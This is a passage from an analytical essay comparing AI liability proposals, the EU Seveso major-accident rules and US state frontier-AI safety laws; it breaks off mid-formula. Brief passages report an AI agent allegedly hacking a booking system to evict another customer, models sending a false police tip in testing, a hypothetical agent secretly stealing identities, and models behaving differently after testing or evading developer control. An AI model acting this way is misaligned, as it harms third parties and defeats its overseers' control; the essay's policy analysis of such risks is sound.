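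The third proposal, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, concerns AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on 7 October 2026, Targeted News Service reported. The Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Act would therefore impose strict liability rather than set a standard of care.

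None of the three proposals is law. The Trump administration favors liability as a substitute for new rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules. But existing law has a gap for AI agents. Stanciuc notes that the main US hacking statute requires proof of intent, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that anyone intended what an agent did on its own.

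### Harms that nobody listed

The best argument for a general duty is that it covers harms no legislator thought to list. *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (Axios, 2026) describes a man in Australia who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. A legislator listing AI dangers in 2023 might have included attacks on power stations, but is unlikely to have thought of fitness classes. Such a list would probably also have missed a case Anthropic disclosed, in which its models sent a false tip to police during testing.

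Ramakrishnan defends negligence law, with qualifications, partly on this ground, calling it the common law's "most general and flexible" basis for a lawsuit. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were drafting a duty confined to catastrophes in September 2026. Such a duty would leave the fitness class to existing law.

The general duty in the AI LEAD Act covers harms that Congress did not foresee, provided that a competent developer would have foreseen them. The Act counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a system's design, which looks like an attempt to include behavior that the developer did not expect. But someone who sues over a careless design must also show that the developer could have reduced a *foreseeable* risk, and someone who sues over a missing warning must show that the developer knew of the danger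 or should have foreseen it.

This limit matters less as incidents accumulate. The first developer whose agent hacked a booking system could argue that nobody expected it, but that argument would fail after several similar incidents. The limit matters more for a catastrophe, because the first case may be the one that does the damage. Even then, a developer would find it hard to call the accident unforeseeable, because developers and outside experts have published warnings about many of the ways a model could cause mass harm. The developer could more easily argue that no one knew what precautions were reasonable.

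### What counts as reasonable when nobody has agreed on it

Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, argued in *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that terms such as "unreasonable risk" have no settled meaning for AI and that there is no agreement on who should define them. In his view, judges without technical training might then shape the industry by accident. He prefers clear, uniform federal rules. The AI LEAD Act does not resolve the problem of undefined terms, because it leaves "reasonable care" undefined. Its strict liability provision does not fully avoid the problem either, since a court must still decide whether a system was defective and "unreasonably" dangerous.

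A developer might test a model for two weeks, find nothing wrong, and release it. If the model later helps someone break into a bank, a court could compare the developer's testing with that of its rivals, as it can compare a bakery's practices with those of other bakeries. But it might find that one rival tests for a week and another for two months, and that neither can show how many accidents its testing prevents.

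Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, expects courts to ask only whether an AI company used well-established safety practices, not whether it should have built the system at all. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025) draws an analogy to an SUV driver who hits a pedestrian. The court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. If Weil is right, the lack of a benchmark mostly protects developers, because a court cannot fault a company for skipping a practice that is not yet established.

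Ryan Calo of the University of Washington told Axios that the threat of negligence suits can still lead AI companies to test their models more and control them better, as it did in computer security. The comparison is fair for an agent that leaves a password exposed, since security engineers know how to prevent that, but weaker for a model that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards, which nobody can yet reliably prevent.

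Weil would judge the AI's conduct by the standard for humans instead of judging the developer's care. He helped design a Rhode Island bill, S358, that takes this approach. Suppose a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly steals strangers' identities. The victims would have to prove that a person who did the same would be liable, and that neither the user nor any company that had adapted the model intended the theft or could have foreseen it. The developer would then have to pay. A court already knows that identity theft is wrong, so it would not need to decide what counts as good AI testing. The method works less well where no human equivalent exists, for example if a model's answers to a million people gradually made them more anxious.

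Supporters of a general duty can also reply that British workplace law began with vague words and acquired content later, through standards and guidance. That process was slow. The accepted meaning of "reasonably practicable" dates from 1949. After the 1974 Act, Britain's general regulations on hazardous substances did not come until 1988, and HSE did not publish *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* until 2001. The duty was workable in the meantime partly because employers already had much good practice to follow, as Parliament had first required guards on factory machinery in 1844.

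A regulator can move faster, as Ofcom did under the Online Safety Act. It published its first codes in December 2024, less than fourteen months after the Act passed, and the duties on illegal content took effect the following March. But Ofcom had been preparing for years, and social networks had more than a decade of experience removing illegal posts. An AI regulator could probably write a code on AI agents' passwords at that speed, but a code on preventing models from deceiving their testers would have to wait until research shows how to do it.

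A legislature can make the wait less harmful by choosing what legal effect its codes have. Under the 1974 Act, an employer that breaks an approved code must show that it met the law some other way, but following the code is no automatic defence. Similarly, under the AI LEAD Act, a system that breaks a safety statute or regulation counts as defective, but one that complies may still be found defective. A California bill, SB 813, instead proposed to shield developers that met standards set by third parties. This would give developers the certainty Frazier wants, but it would have the same weakness as Ofcom's codes, in a field where the first standards are likely to miss a lot.

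The burden of proof matters even more. In a British prosecution, the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more, so uncertainty about what is reasonable counts against the employer. Under the AI LEAD Act's rule on careless design, the victim usually has to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. However, the court may infer a defect from the circumstances, and it may dispense with proof of an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". After a new kind of accident, the developer may be the only party able to identify the alternatives. A general duty adopted before good practice exists would therefore protect people much better if the developer had to justify its choices.

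## The Seveso rules for sites that could cause a major accident

The EU's Seveso rules make companies justify their safety measures to a regulator before anything goes wrong. The rules were a response to accidents in the 1970s.

### Flixborough, Seveso and the 1982 directive

In 1974 an explosion destroyed a chemical plant at Flixborough in northern England, killing 28 workers and causing extensive damage outside the site. The Health and Safety Commission, which then oversaw HSE, appointed a committee of experts on major hazards. Rushton and Finch (2018), in *Experiences in ALARP Demonstration*, describe the committee's strategy as identifying the dangerous sites, making their operators control the hazards, and limiting the effects of any accident that still happens.

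On 10 July 1976, a reaction ran out of control at ICMESA, a chemical works near Milan that made an ingredient for weedkillers. The reaction produced dioxin, a very poisonous and long-lasting substance that the company did not intend to make, and a cloud of it drifted over the town of Seveso. *Seveso, 50 years on* (Magenta, 2026) partly blames faster production and poor management of procedures. According to *Manual of European Environmental Policy* (Farmer, 2012), nobody died, but the dioxin contaminated the land and led to the slaughter of many animals.

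Britain, Italy and the Netherlands were each planning their own laws, and the European Commission wanted comparable rules everywhere. The European Community adopted the first Seveso directive in June 1982, and the British committee's proposals strongly influenced it. One clause, on a country's duties to its neighbours when an accident could cross the border, took an extra 18 months to agree. France feared that it would have to accept something similar for its nuclear power stations.

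Later accidents changed the rules. In 1984 a leak of methyl isocyanate from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed at least 3,000 people, and in 1987 the Community lowered the quantities at which that chemical and several others bring a site under the directive. A chemical spill into the Rhine at Basle in 1986 led the Community to extend the directive to more warehouses. After a fertiliser plant in Toulouse exploded in 2001, the EU tightened the rules on ammonium nitrate. A list of dangerous things needs updates like these, and lawmakers made them only after an accident had exposed a gap in the rules.

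### How Britain combined the two kinds of rule

Britain kept its general duty and added the Seveso requirements to it, currently through the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH). A site that holds slightly too little chlorine to fall under COMAH must still protect its workers and neighbours so far as is reasonably practicable.

Rushton and Finch, who advise companies on these rules, argue that COMAH adds little to the precautions a site must take. Companies have had to reduce risks since 1974, and since 1999 all but the smallest have had to record how they assess them. They say the new requirement in COMAH is that a company must show its reasoning to the regulator.

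Under the general duty, an inspector may first see the company's reasoning after an accident, when the company has a motive to improve it. COMAH requires the most dangerous sites to submit that reasoning before they open. Rushton and Finch point out that a safety report can also help companies, which bear the burden of proof in a prosecution, by letting them "get their defence in first". The Seveso rules also make public authorities plan for accidents and control building near the site, which a general duty on employers could not do.

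### Which sites the directive covers

The current law, known as Seveso III, is the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012). It divides covered sites into a lower tier and an upper tier, according to how much of each dangerous substance they hold or are likely to hold at any one time. Its first annex, in which the European Union sets the thresholds, names 48 substances or groups of substances and covers many others by category, such as flammable gases. Some examples show how widely the quantities vary:

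| Substance | Lower tier (tonnes) | Upper tier (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Phosgene | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Hydrogen | 5 | 50 |
| Chlorine | 10 | 25 |
| Anhydrous ammonia | 50 | 200 |
| Methanol | 500 | 5,000 |
| Petrol and other petroleum products | 2,500 | 25,000 |

Methyl isocyanate, the gas released at Bhopal, has a single threshold of 150 kilograms. The threshold for the most toxic dioxins is one kilogram. A plant like ICMESA would store no dioxin, so the directive also counts substances that could foreseeably form if a process went out of control.

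A company could hold a little less than the threshold amount of several substances and still have a very dangerous site. The directive prevents this with an aggregation rule. If no single substance reaches its threshold, the company divides each quantity *q* by the threshold *Q* for that substance and adds the results. The site is covered if

*q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + … ≥ 1.*

Suppose a company plans a plant with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of anhydrous ammonia, which is also toxic. For the lower tier, the sum is

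6/10 + 25/50 = 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1,

so the directive applies, although neither substance would have triggered it alone. For the upper tier, the sum is

6/25 + 25/200 = 0.24 + 0.125 = 0.365,

so the plant stays in the lower tier. If the company raised its chlorine stock to 22 tonnes, the upper-tier sum would be 1.005 and the plant would move up.

The company must do the calculation separately for dangers to health, physical dangers such as fire, and dangers to the environment. Toxic substances at 0.6 of their threshold and flammable ones at 0.5 therefore do not bring a site under the directive, unless one of the substances is both toxic and flammable. The company may ignore amounts up to 2% of the threshold if they are stored where they could not set off a major accident elsewhere on the site. For chlorine, 2% of the lower-tier threshold is 200 kilograms.

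A threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. This can make a site safer, since a site that holds less chlorine, for example, has less to leak. But a company that halves its stock may need twice as many deliveries, and the directive does not cover road or rail transport outside the site. It also excludes military sites, radiation hazards, offshore oil and gas, and most mining.

Regulators can weigh chlorine, and its effects on the lungs do not change over time. Regulators of frontier AI have no comparable quantity to measure, although some laws rely on the amount of computing power used to train a model.

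### What the operator has to do

Before building the plant with 6 tonnes of chlorine, the company must send the regulator a notification. The notification gives the company's name and address, the person in charge, the substances and their quantities, what the plant will do, and anything nearby that could cause an accident or make one worse. The company must also tell the regulator in advance about significant changes, such as a larger chlorine tank.

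The company must then write a major-accident prevention policy that sets out its aims, its managers' responsibilities and a commitment to keep improving. It also needs a system for carrying out the policy, including training and changes to equipment. HSE's *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)* describes the policy as usually a short, simple document. The company must review the policy at least every five years.

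If the company wants to hold 22 tonnes of chlorine, it must also produce a safety report. Other industries and many proposals for AI call this kind of document a safety case. The report describes each way a major accident might happen, how likely it is or under what conditions it could occur, and what the company has done to prevent it and limit the harm. For the chlorine tank, that would include a burst pipe, wind that might carry the gas towards houses, and the valves that should stop the flow.

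The company submits the safety report a reasonable time before it makes the change. The regulator must examine the report and give the company its conclusions before construction or operation begins. The regulator can forbid the plant to open, but the directive does not require formal approval, so this is not quite a licence. The company must review the report at least every five years, after a major accident, and whenever new facts justify it, including lessons from near misses. In Britain, the regulator charges companies for the time it spends on this work.

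Upper-tier sites also need two emergency plans. The company writes an internal plan for the site, consulting the people who work there. Public authorities write an external plan for the surrounding area, which might include telling residents to stay indoors with the windows shut. They have up to two years to write it after receiving the company's information, so a new plant may open before its external plan exists. The company and the authorities must review and test their plans at least every three years.

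Planning authorities must take the danger into account when they decide where new plants may go and what others may build near existing ones. In the long term, they must maintain appropriate distances between covered sites and homes, public buildings and major roads. In Britain, planning law deals with these distances. Regulators must also look for "domino effects", where a fire at one site could spread to the next, and make neighbouring operators share information.

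The public can find out what every covered site does, which dangerous substances it holds and when an inspector last visited. At least every five years, people who could be harmed by an upper-tier site must receive instructions on what to do in an accident, without having to ask for them. They can also request the safety report, or an edited version if parts of it are confidential.

Inspectors must visit upper-tier sites at least once a year and lower-tier sites at least every three years, unless the regulator has set a different timetable after a systematic appraisal of the hazards. They must check that the safety report matches conditions at the plant, but they can visit before receiving one.

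The regulator must stop a site from operating if its measures against major accidents are seriously deficient, and may stop it if a required document is late. The second power is unusual because the regulator can use it without first finding a danger, which an ordinary British prohibition notice requires. The company can appeal in either case.

### "All necessary measures"

Besides meeting these specific requirements, every operator in both tiers must take "all necessary measures" to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences, and must be able to prove at any time that it has done so. Article 5 of the directive, which imposes this broad duty, does not mention cost.

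Taken literally, "all necessary measures" might require a company to close its plant, because nothing else would rule out an accident. HSE argues that the duty to limit the consequences of accidents implies that some risk will remain, so it reads a principle of proportionality into the phrase. For risks to people, it asks whether the company has reduced them as far as is reasonably practicable, as under the general duty. For risks to the environment, it asks for the best available technology.

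HSE reduced the test for risks to people to two questions in guidance to its inspectors, which it has since withdrawn. For each accident it had identified, the company was to ask "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" The company can answer the second question by showing that a measure would cost grossly more than it is worth.

The British reading is sensible but not the only possible one. A company can hardly avoid weighing cost at some point, and the directive requires the prevention policy to be proportionate to the hazards. But a measure that is proportionate to the hazard might still be ruinously expensive, and the directive does not clearly excuse the company from taking it. The European Court of Justice's 2007 judgment on the British standard concerned the workplace safety directive, so it did not settle this point. Because Britain has left the EU,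 the Commission can no longer take it to court over the COMAH wording.

### What victims receive

The directive contains no scheme for compensating victims. It does not say who is liable to them, require the operator or regulator to pay them, or cap liability. After a major accident, the operator must tell the regulator what happened, which substances were involved, and how it will limit the lasting effects and prevent a recurrence. The regulator must investigate, make the operator take any necessary remedial action, and inform the people affected.

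If chlorine from the plant injured a neighbour, the neighbour would have to claim compensation under ordinary national law. The safety report might help the neighbour, since it records which dangers the company knew about, but it could equally help the company show that it had taken care. If the accident bankrupted the company, the neighbour could be left with unpaid hospital bills, however good the safety report was.

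### The accident record

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) gives the fullest recent figures, which cover 2019 to 2022. The directive applied to 11,059 sites in 2022, about 43% of them in the upper tier. Only some were chemical plants. Power supply accounted for 15% of sites, fuel storage for 11%, and wholesale and retail for 9%.

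The European Commission's *Seveso III Implementation Report* (2025) puts the number of major accidents at under 22 a year. This figure is too high in one respect and too low in another.

The Commission's figure for major accidents per year is too high because the Commission divided all 87 events published in its accident database by four years. Only 62 of those events were major accidents; 24 were near misses and one was something else. Counting only the major accidents gives 15.5 a year, or about one for every 700 sites.

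It is too low because the database was incomplete. Reports typically appear six months to two years after an accident, and the database leaves out accidents still under investigation. It showed 24 major accidents for 2021 but only 6 for 2022, so some of the apparent improvement probably reflects reporting delays. The count of deaths is also unreliable. The Commission's text gives 40 for the four years, but the yearly numbers in its chart add up to 24. The chart shows no deaths in 2021, when an explosion at a waste plant in Leverkusen, Germany, killed seven people.

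An accident can also count as major without hurting anyone. The European Union requires countries to report any accident that kills someone or involves at least 5% of the upper-tier quantity of a substance. For chlorine, that threshold is 1.25 tonnes. Only 21 of the reported events killed anyone, and only one of the 40 deaths occurred off site. The annual count does not weight accidents by severity, so an accident on the scale of Bhopal would count as a single event.

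The Commission also found weaknesses in how countries apply the rules:

- **Inspections.** Inspectors visited 65% of upper-tier sites at least once a year, down from 69% in the previous period. The other sites were on timetables based on an appraisal of their hazards, which the directive allows. Inspections of lower-tier sites improved, with 86% visited at least every three years, up from 65%.
- **Emergency plans.** In 2022, authorities had not tested 21% of external plans in the previous three years. They mostly blamed the pandemic, and some also lacked staff or money. About 4% of upper-tier sites had neither an external plan nor an exemption, though some of these may be reporting mistakes.
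- **Public information.** For 4% of upper-tier sites, nobody had actively told the people nearby what to do in an accident. The figure was 9% in the previous period.

The record on planning looks better over a longer period. Farmer reports that only 34% of upper-tier sites had an external plan in 2002, twenty years after the first directive, but 91% had one by 2008. Between 2019 and 2022, nine countries also used their power to prohibit operation, at 67 sites in all.

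Some countries have still not written the directive into national law correctly, although the deadline was in 2015. The Commission had six cases open over this in 2025. CDE Almería's *La Comisión remite a Polonia al TJUE por incumplir la Directiva Seveso* (2026) reported in November that the Commission was taking Poland to the European Court of Justice.

### Did the directive prevent accidents?

The Commission presents its figures as evidence that the directive "significantly contributes" to keeping major accidents rare. The figures show that major accidents are rare at covered sites, but not why.

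As with British workplace deaths, comparing figures over time is a poor way to tell what caused a change. Countries reported 79 major accidents from 2006 to 2008, or about 26 a year, more than in 2019–2022. But since then Britain, which had about 8% of the sites, has left the EU, the list of covered substances has changed, and equipment has presumably improved. The latest figures are also the least complete.

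A better method would be to compare sites just above a threshold with similar sites just below it. A plant with 10.5 tonnes of chlorine is hardly more dangerous than one with 9.5 tonnes, so a large difference in their accident rates would probably be due to the rules. This comparison is not possible with the Commission's database, because the directive defines a major accident as one at a site it covers, so a serious leak at the plant with 9.5 tonnes would not count.

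Other evidence is indirect. A 2008 study drew on the views of companies in eight countries and concluded that the directive had improved safety with little effect on competitiveness. Companies have reasons to complain about regulation, so their approval is some evidence for this conclusion, but they also have reasons to describe their own sites as safe.

In the 1990s, the Commission analysed 130 major accidents since 1982 and concluded that existing knowledge and proper management could have prevented 95% of them. Hindsight probably inflates that figure, but it still suggests that a law can prevent many chemical accidents by making companies apply what engineers already know, which is the purpose of a safety report. It also shows that many companies failed to apply that knowledge while the first directive was in force. The finding is weaker evidence about frontier AI, where missing knowledge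 is a larger part of the problem.

### When a safety report becomes paperwork

A safety report can satisfy the regulator without making anyone safer. The best-documented example comes from the British air force, which used safety cases for its aircraft, though the Seveso rules do not cover it.

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had touched a very hot pipe. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Not long before the accident, the aircraft's safety case had concluded that the Nimrod was safe. It missed the danger from the pipe, which had existed for decades.

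The review called the safety case a "lamentable job from start to finish", in a passage reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a box-ticking exercise when it was the best chance of finding the fault.

Haddon-Cave, by then a judge, explained how this had happened in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). The Ministry of Defence had paid the aircraft's manufacturer several hundred thousand pounds to write the safety case. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had no part in writing it, and few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, although it had not properly dealt with 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

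He found similar faults in military safety cases generally. They were too long, partly because consultants had to justify their invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Their writers also argued that the equipment was safe instead of looking for ways it might not be. Auditors checked that the writers had followed the right process, but not whether their conclusions were true.

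These faults also appeared outside the armed forces. A former inspector told the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London that railway auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. Rushton and Finch, drawing on their work on industrial sites, describe a safety report that only the company's safety manager and the control room had copies of, which left it unclear how the directors could have understood the risks they were responsible for.

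The Seveso directive provides some protection against this. A safety report must name the organisations that helped to write it, so a regulator can see when a company has handed the work to consultants. Inspectors must also compare the report with the plant. But the directive requires the company to consult its workers only on the internal emergency plan, not on the safety report, so the company can still leave out the people who know the equipment best. And an inspector who knows much less than the company may be able to check only the process the company followed.

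Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he considered invaluable when people used them properly. He recommended making them short and readable, and renaming them "risk cases" to discourage writers from assuming an aircraft was safe. He also wanted the armed forces to write their own, with a major role for the people who flew and repaired the aircraft.

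## AI rules that apply only to catastrophic harm

Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law for the developers of the most powerful AI models. I think these laws have much the same structure as the Seveso rules, though none of them mentions Seveso. Each law uses a threshold to pick out a few developers and requires them to plan for rare and very large accidents, publish safety documents and report incidents. The main difference is that a chemical regulator can forbid a plant to open, whereas none of these laws lets a state stop a model's release because the model is dangerous.

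The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three laws, defends this restraint. It calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

### From SB 1047 to three state laws

California's first attempt was stricter. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as a biological weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

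Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), a paper from the technology industry association CCIA, attributes the veto to concerns that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. Newsom also objected to singling out the largest and most expensive models, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

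Newsom then convened an expert group that recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes the resulting bill, SB 53, as a weaker sequel that tries to put those recommendations into law. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, although it kept a threshold based on computing power. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the same shift from liability to transparency in bills from New York and Michigan.

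New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). In March 2026 she signed the amendment, which replaced most of the act's text with text from California's law.

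Illinois followed in July 2026 and also required a yearly outside audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes this as the first such requirement in the country. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI endorsed the bill after opposing similar ones. A discussion draft in the House of Representatives, the Great American AI Act, would turn the three-state model into federal law. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* notes that the draft would also add a product-safety regime.

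### What counts as a catastrophe

All three states use the same definition of catastrophic risk, which appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the California statute. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do at least one of these things:

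- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This list can matter more than the numbers. If a criminal used a model as a programming assistant to write a worm that destroyed $10 billion worth of computers, the case would seem to fall outside the definition because a human directed the work. The same attack would count if an AI agent had planned and launched it on its own.

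The dollar thresholds in the state laws mainly determine which dangers a developer must plan for. Nobody can tell in advance whether an escaped agent would do $900 million of damage or $2 billion, so a developer that takes the danger seriously has to plan for it either way. Under a liability rule that covered only accidents above $1 billion, by contrast, a developer that caused $900 million of damage would owe nothing.

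The same definition does not help victims recover their losses. The New York and Illinois laws expressly create no new right to sue, and in California only the Attorney General can seek the penalties. Victims keep their existing claims. Compensating victims would take a different kind of law, such as the strict-liability bill that the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, has proposed.

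### Six laws and drafts side by side

Two federal drafts would go further than the state laws. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating one in September 2026. Anthropic wrote the other, which Politico published in October and Tom's Hardware summarised in *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. The table compares both drafts with the state laws and the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk".

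| Law or draft | Models covered | Harm covered | Main duties | Enforcement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ training operations; main duties only for developers with revenue over $500 million | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | Attorney General; up to $1 million per violation | In force |
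| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Same as California | As in California, but report within 72 hours; file ownership and contact details | Attorney General; up to $1 million, then $3 million per further violation | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Same as California | Same as California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Same maximum penalties as New York | In force from 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
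| EU AI Act | Presumed above 10²⁵ training operations; the Commission can designate others | Systemic risk, with no numerical line | Test the model, reduce its risks, secure it, report serious incidents | Commission; fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; can order a recall | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Models with the most advanced capabilities | Catastrophic risks | Design products with the goal of preventing catastrophe | Government could block a release; the company could challenge this in court | Under negotiation in September 2026, with no published text |
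| Anthropic's draft | Frontier models | More than 50 people killed or injured, or $1 billion in damage | Periodic evaluation by a third party registered with the Commerce Department | Government could block a model by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court | Leaked in October 2026; Anthropic promised changes |

The two federal drafts differ in who has to go to court. Under the Senate draft, Stan reports, the government could block a model and the company would have to challenge the decision. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to convince a court before blocking a model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). If nobody can prove whether a new model is safe, the Senate draft would probably keep it off the market during the case, and Anthropic's would allow its release.

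The two drafts also leave room for disagreement about who tests the models. The Senate negotiators had not settled this in September, and Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Anthropic's draft would let a developer pay its own evaluator, as long as the payment did not affect the evaluator's independence. Chemical companies also pay the British regulator for its time, but they can't choose a different regulator.

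### Who can reject a safety framework?

The main document the state laws require is a safety framework, in which a developer explains how it tests models for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it protects its models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models inside the company. Unlike a Seveso safety report, which covers one plant, the framework covers the developer's general approach. For each new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risks. Together, the framework and the transparency report are the closest equivalent to a Seveso safety report.

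AI developers' safety documents reach the authorities much later in the process than chemical companies' do. A chemical company must wait for the regulator's conclusions on its safety report before it starts up a plant. An AI developer may publish its transparency report on the day it releases the model, and no official has to read it. For models that a developer uses internally, California's Office of Emergency Services receives a summary of any risk assessment, normally every three months. The office can't reject the assessment or order the developer to stop using the model.

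The states can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework. Suppose a company promises not to release a model that could help a novice make a pathogen until outside experts have tested its safeguards. If it releases the model without that test, California's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, and less for larger ones. The EU's limit for a company just above the threshold would be around 3%.

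The company can also avoid the penalty by promising less. The state laws list the topics a framework must address but set no minimum level of safety. A company may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Public embarrassment might deter it from doing so, but a developer that promised little from the start has few commitments it could be penalized for breaking. The Seveso rules don't allow this, because every operator must take "all necessary measures" regardless of what it promised in its own documents.

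The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, under which companies must disclose their risks and investors decide for themselves whether to buy. Disclosure is a weaker safeguard under the Illinois law, because investors who read a bad disclosure can refuse to buy the shares, but people who live near a laboratory where someone is using a model to build a weapon have no similar choice.

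*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends the California approach as a way to learn. Companies have most of the technical knowledge, so they design the safeguards, and government checks their claims. The evidence this produces can support better laws later, whereas rules written now might lock in the wrong measures. The paper adds that California still has to improve its ability to evaluate models. I find the argument for starting this way persuasive, but SB 53 relies much more on trusting companies than on checking their claims. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

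The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amending bill, bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a license, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. By contrast, a chemical company must tell its regulator which dangerous substances are on its site. New York's new AI office can write further rules, though, and may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks.

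The Illinois audit is the closest any of the three states comes to an inspection. An auditor with no financial interest in the developer must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted ones. The auditor mainly reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and assesses its internal controls. An auditor could therefore find that a company had faithfully followed a bad framework, much as auditors of British military safety cases checked the process and not the conclusions. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer then publishes a redacted report, and the state is entitled only to that version.

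The EU comes closer to the Seveso regime. The Commission can demand documents, test an AI model itself, and order the developer to restrict or recall it. The Commission still doesn't have to reach a conclusion about a model before its release.

### What safety cases add

A safety case covers one system, so it resembles a Seveso safety report more closely than a general framework does. OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

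Reviewing a model before staff use it improves on publishing a document at release. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) warn in *Catastrophic Liability* that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, out of regulators' sight, to speed up their own research. But a company that reviews its own safety case is judging its own work, and it loses money if it rejects the case. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that formal compliance had coexisted with "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

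Outside review can add a lot to a developer's own risk assessment. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, or pursuing goals their developer did not intend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the claim in October 2026 in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

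METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR could only publish its opinion, whereas a regulator with the same doubts about a chemical plant could keep the plant closed.

It had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these made it think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report would probably have been too reassured. Developers have good reasons to withhold some material, since describing a gap in their monitoring could help an attacker, so publication can't replace a regulator with full access.

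Published documents may still matter in court. Kierans and colleagues note that American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, which can be stricter than common practice. In 1932 a court held tugboat owners responsible for lost cargo because their boats had no working radio receivers, although most tugs had none. A victim could cite a developer's broken promise, or argue that even the industry's usual framework was too weak.

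### Does training compute measure danger?

Ten tonnes of chlorine are about as dangerous in one company's tank as in another's. The state laws use training compute, the number of operations that go into training a model, as a substitute for such a quantity. A common rule of thumb for language models is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

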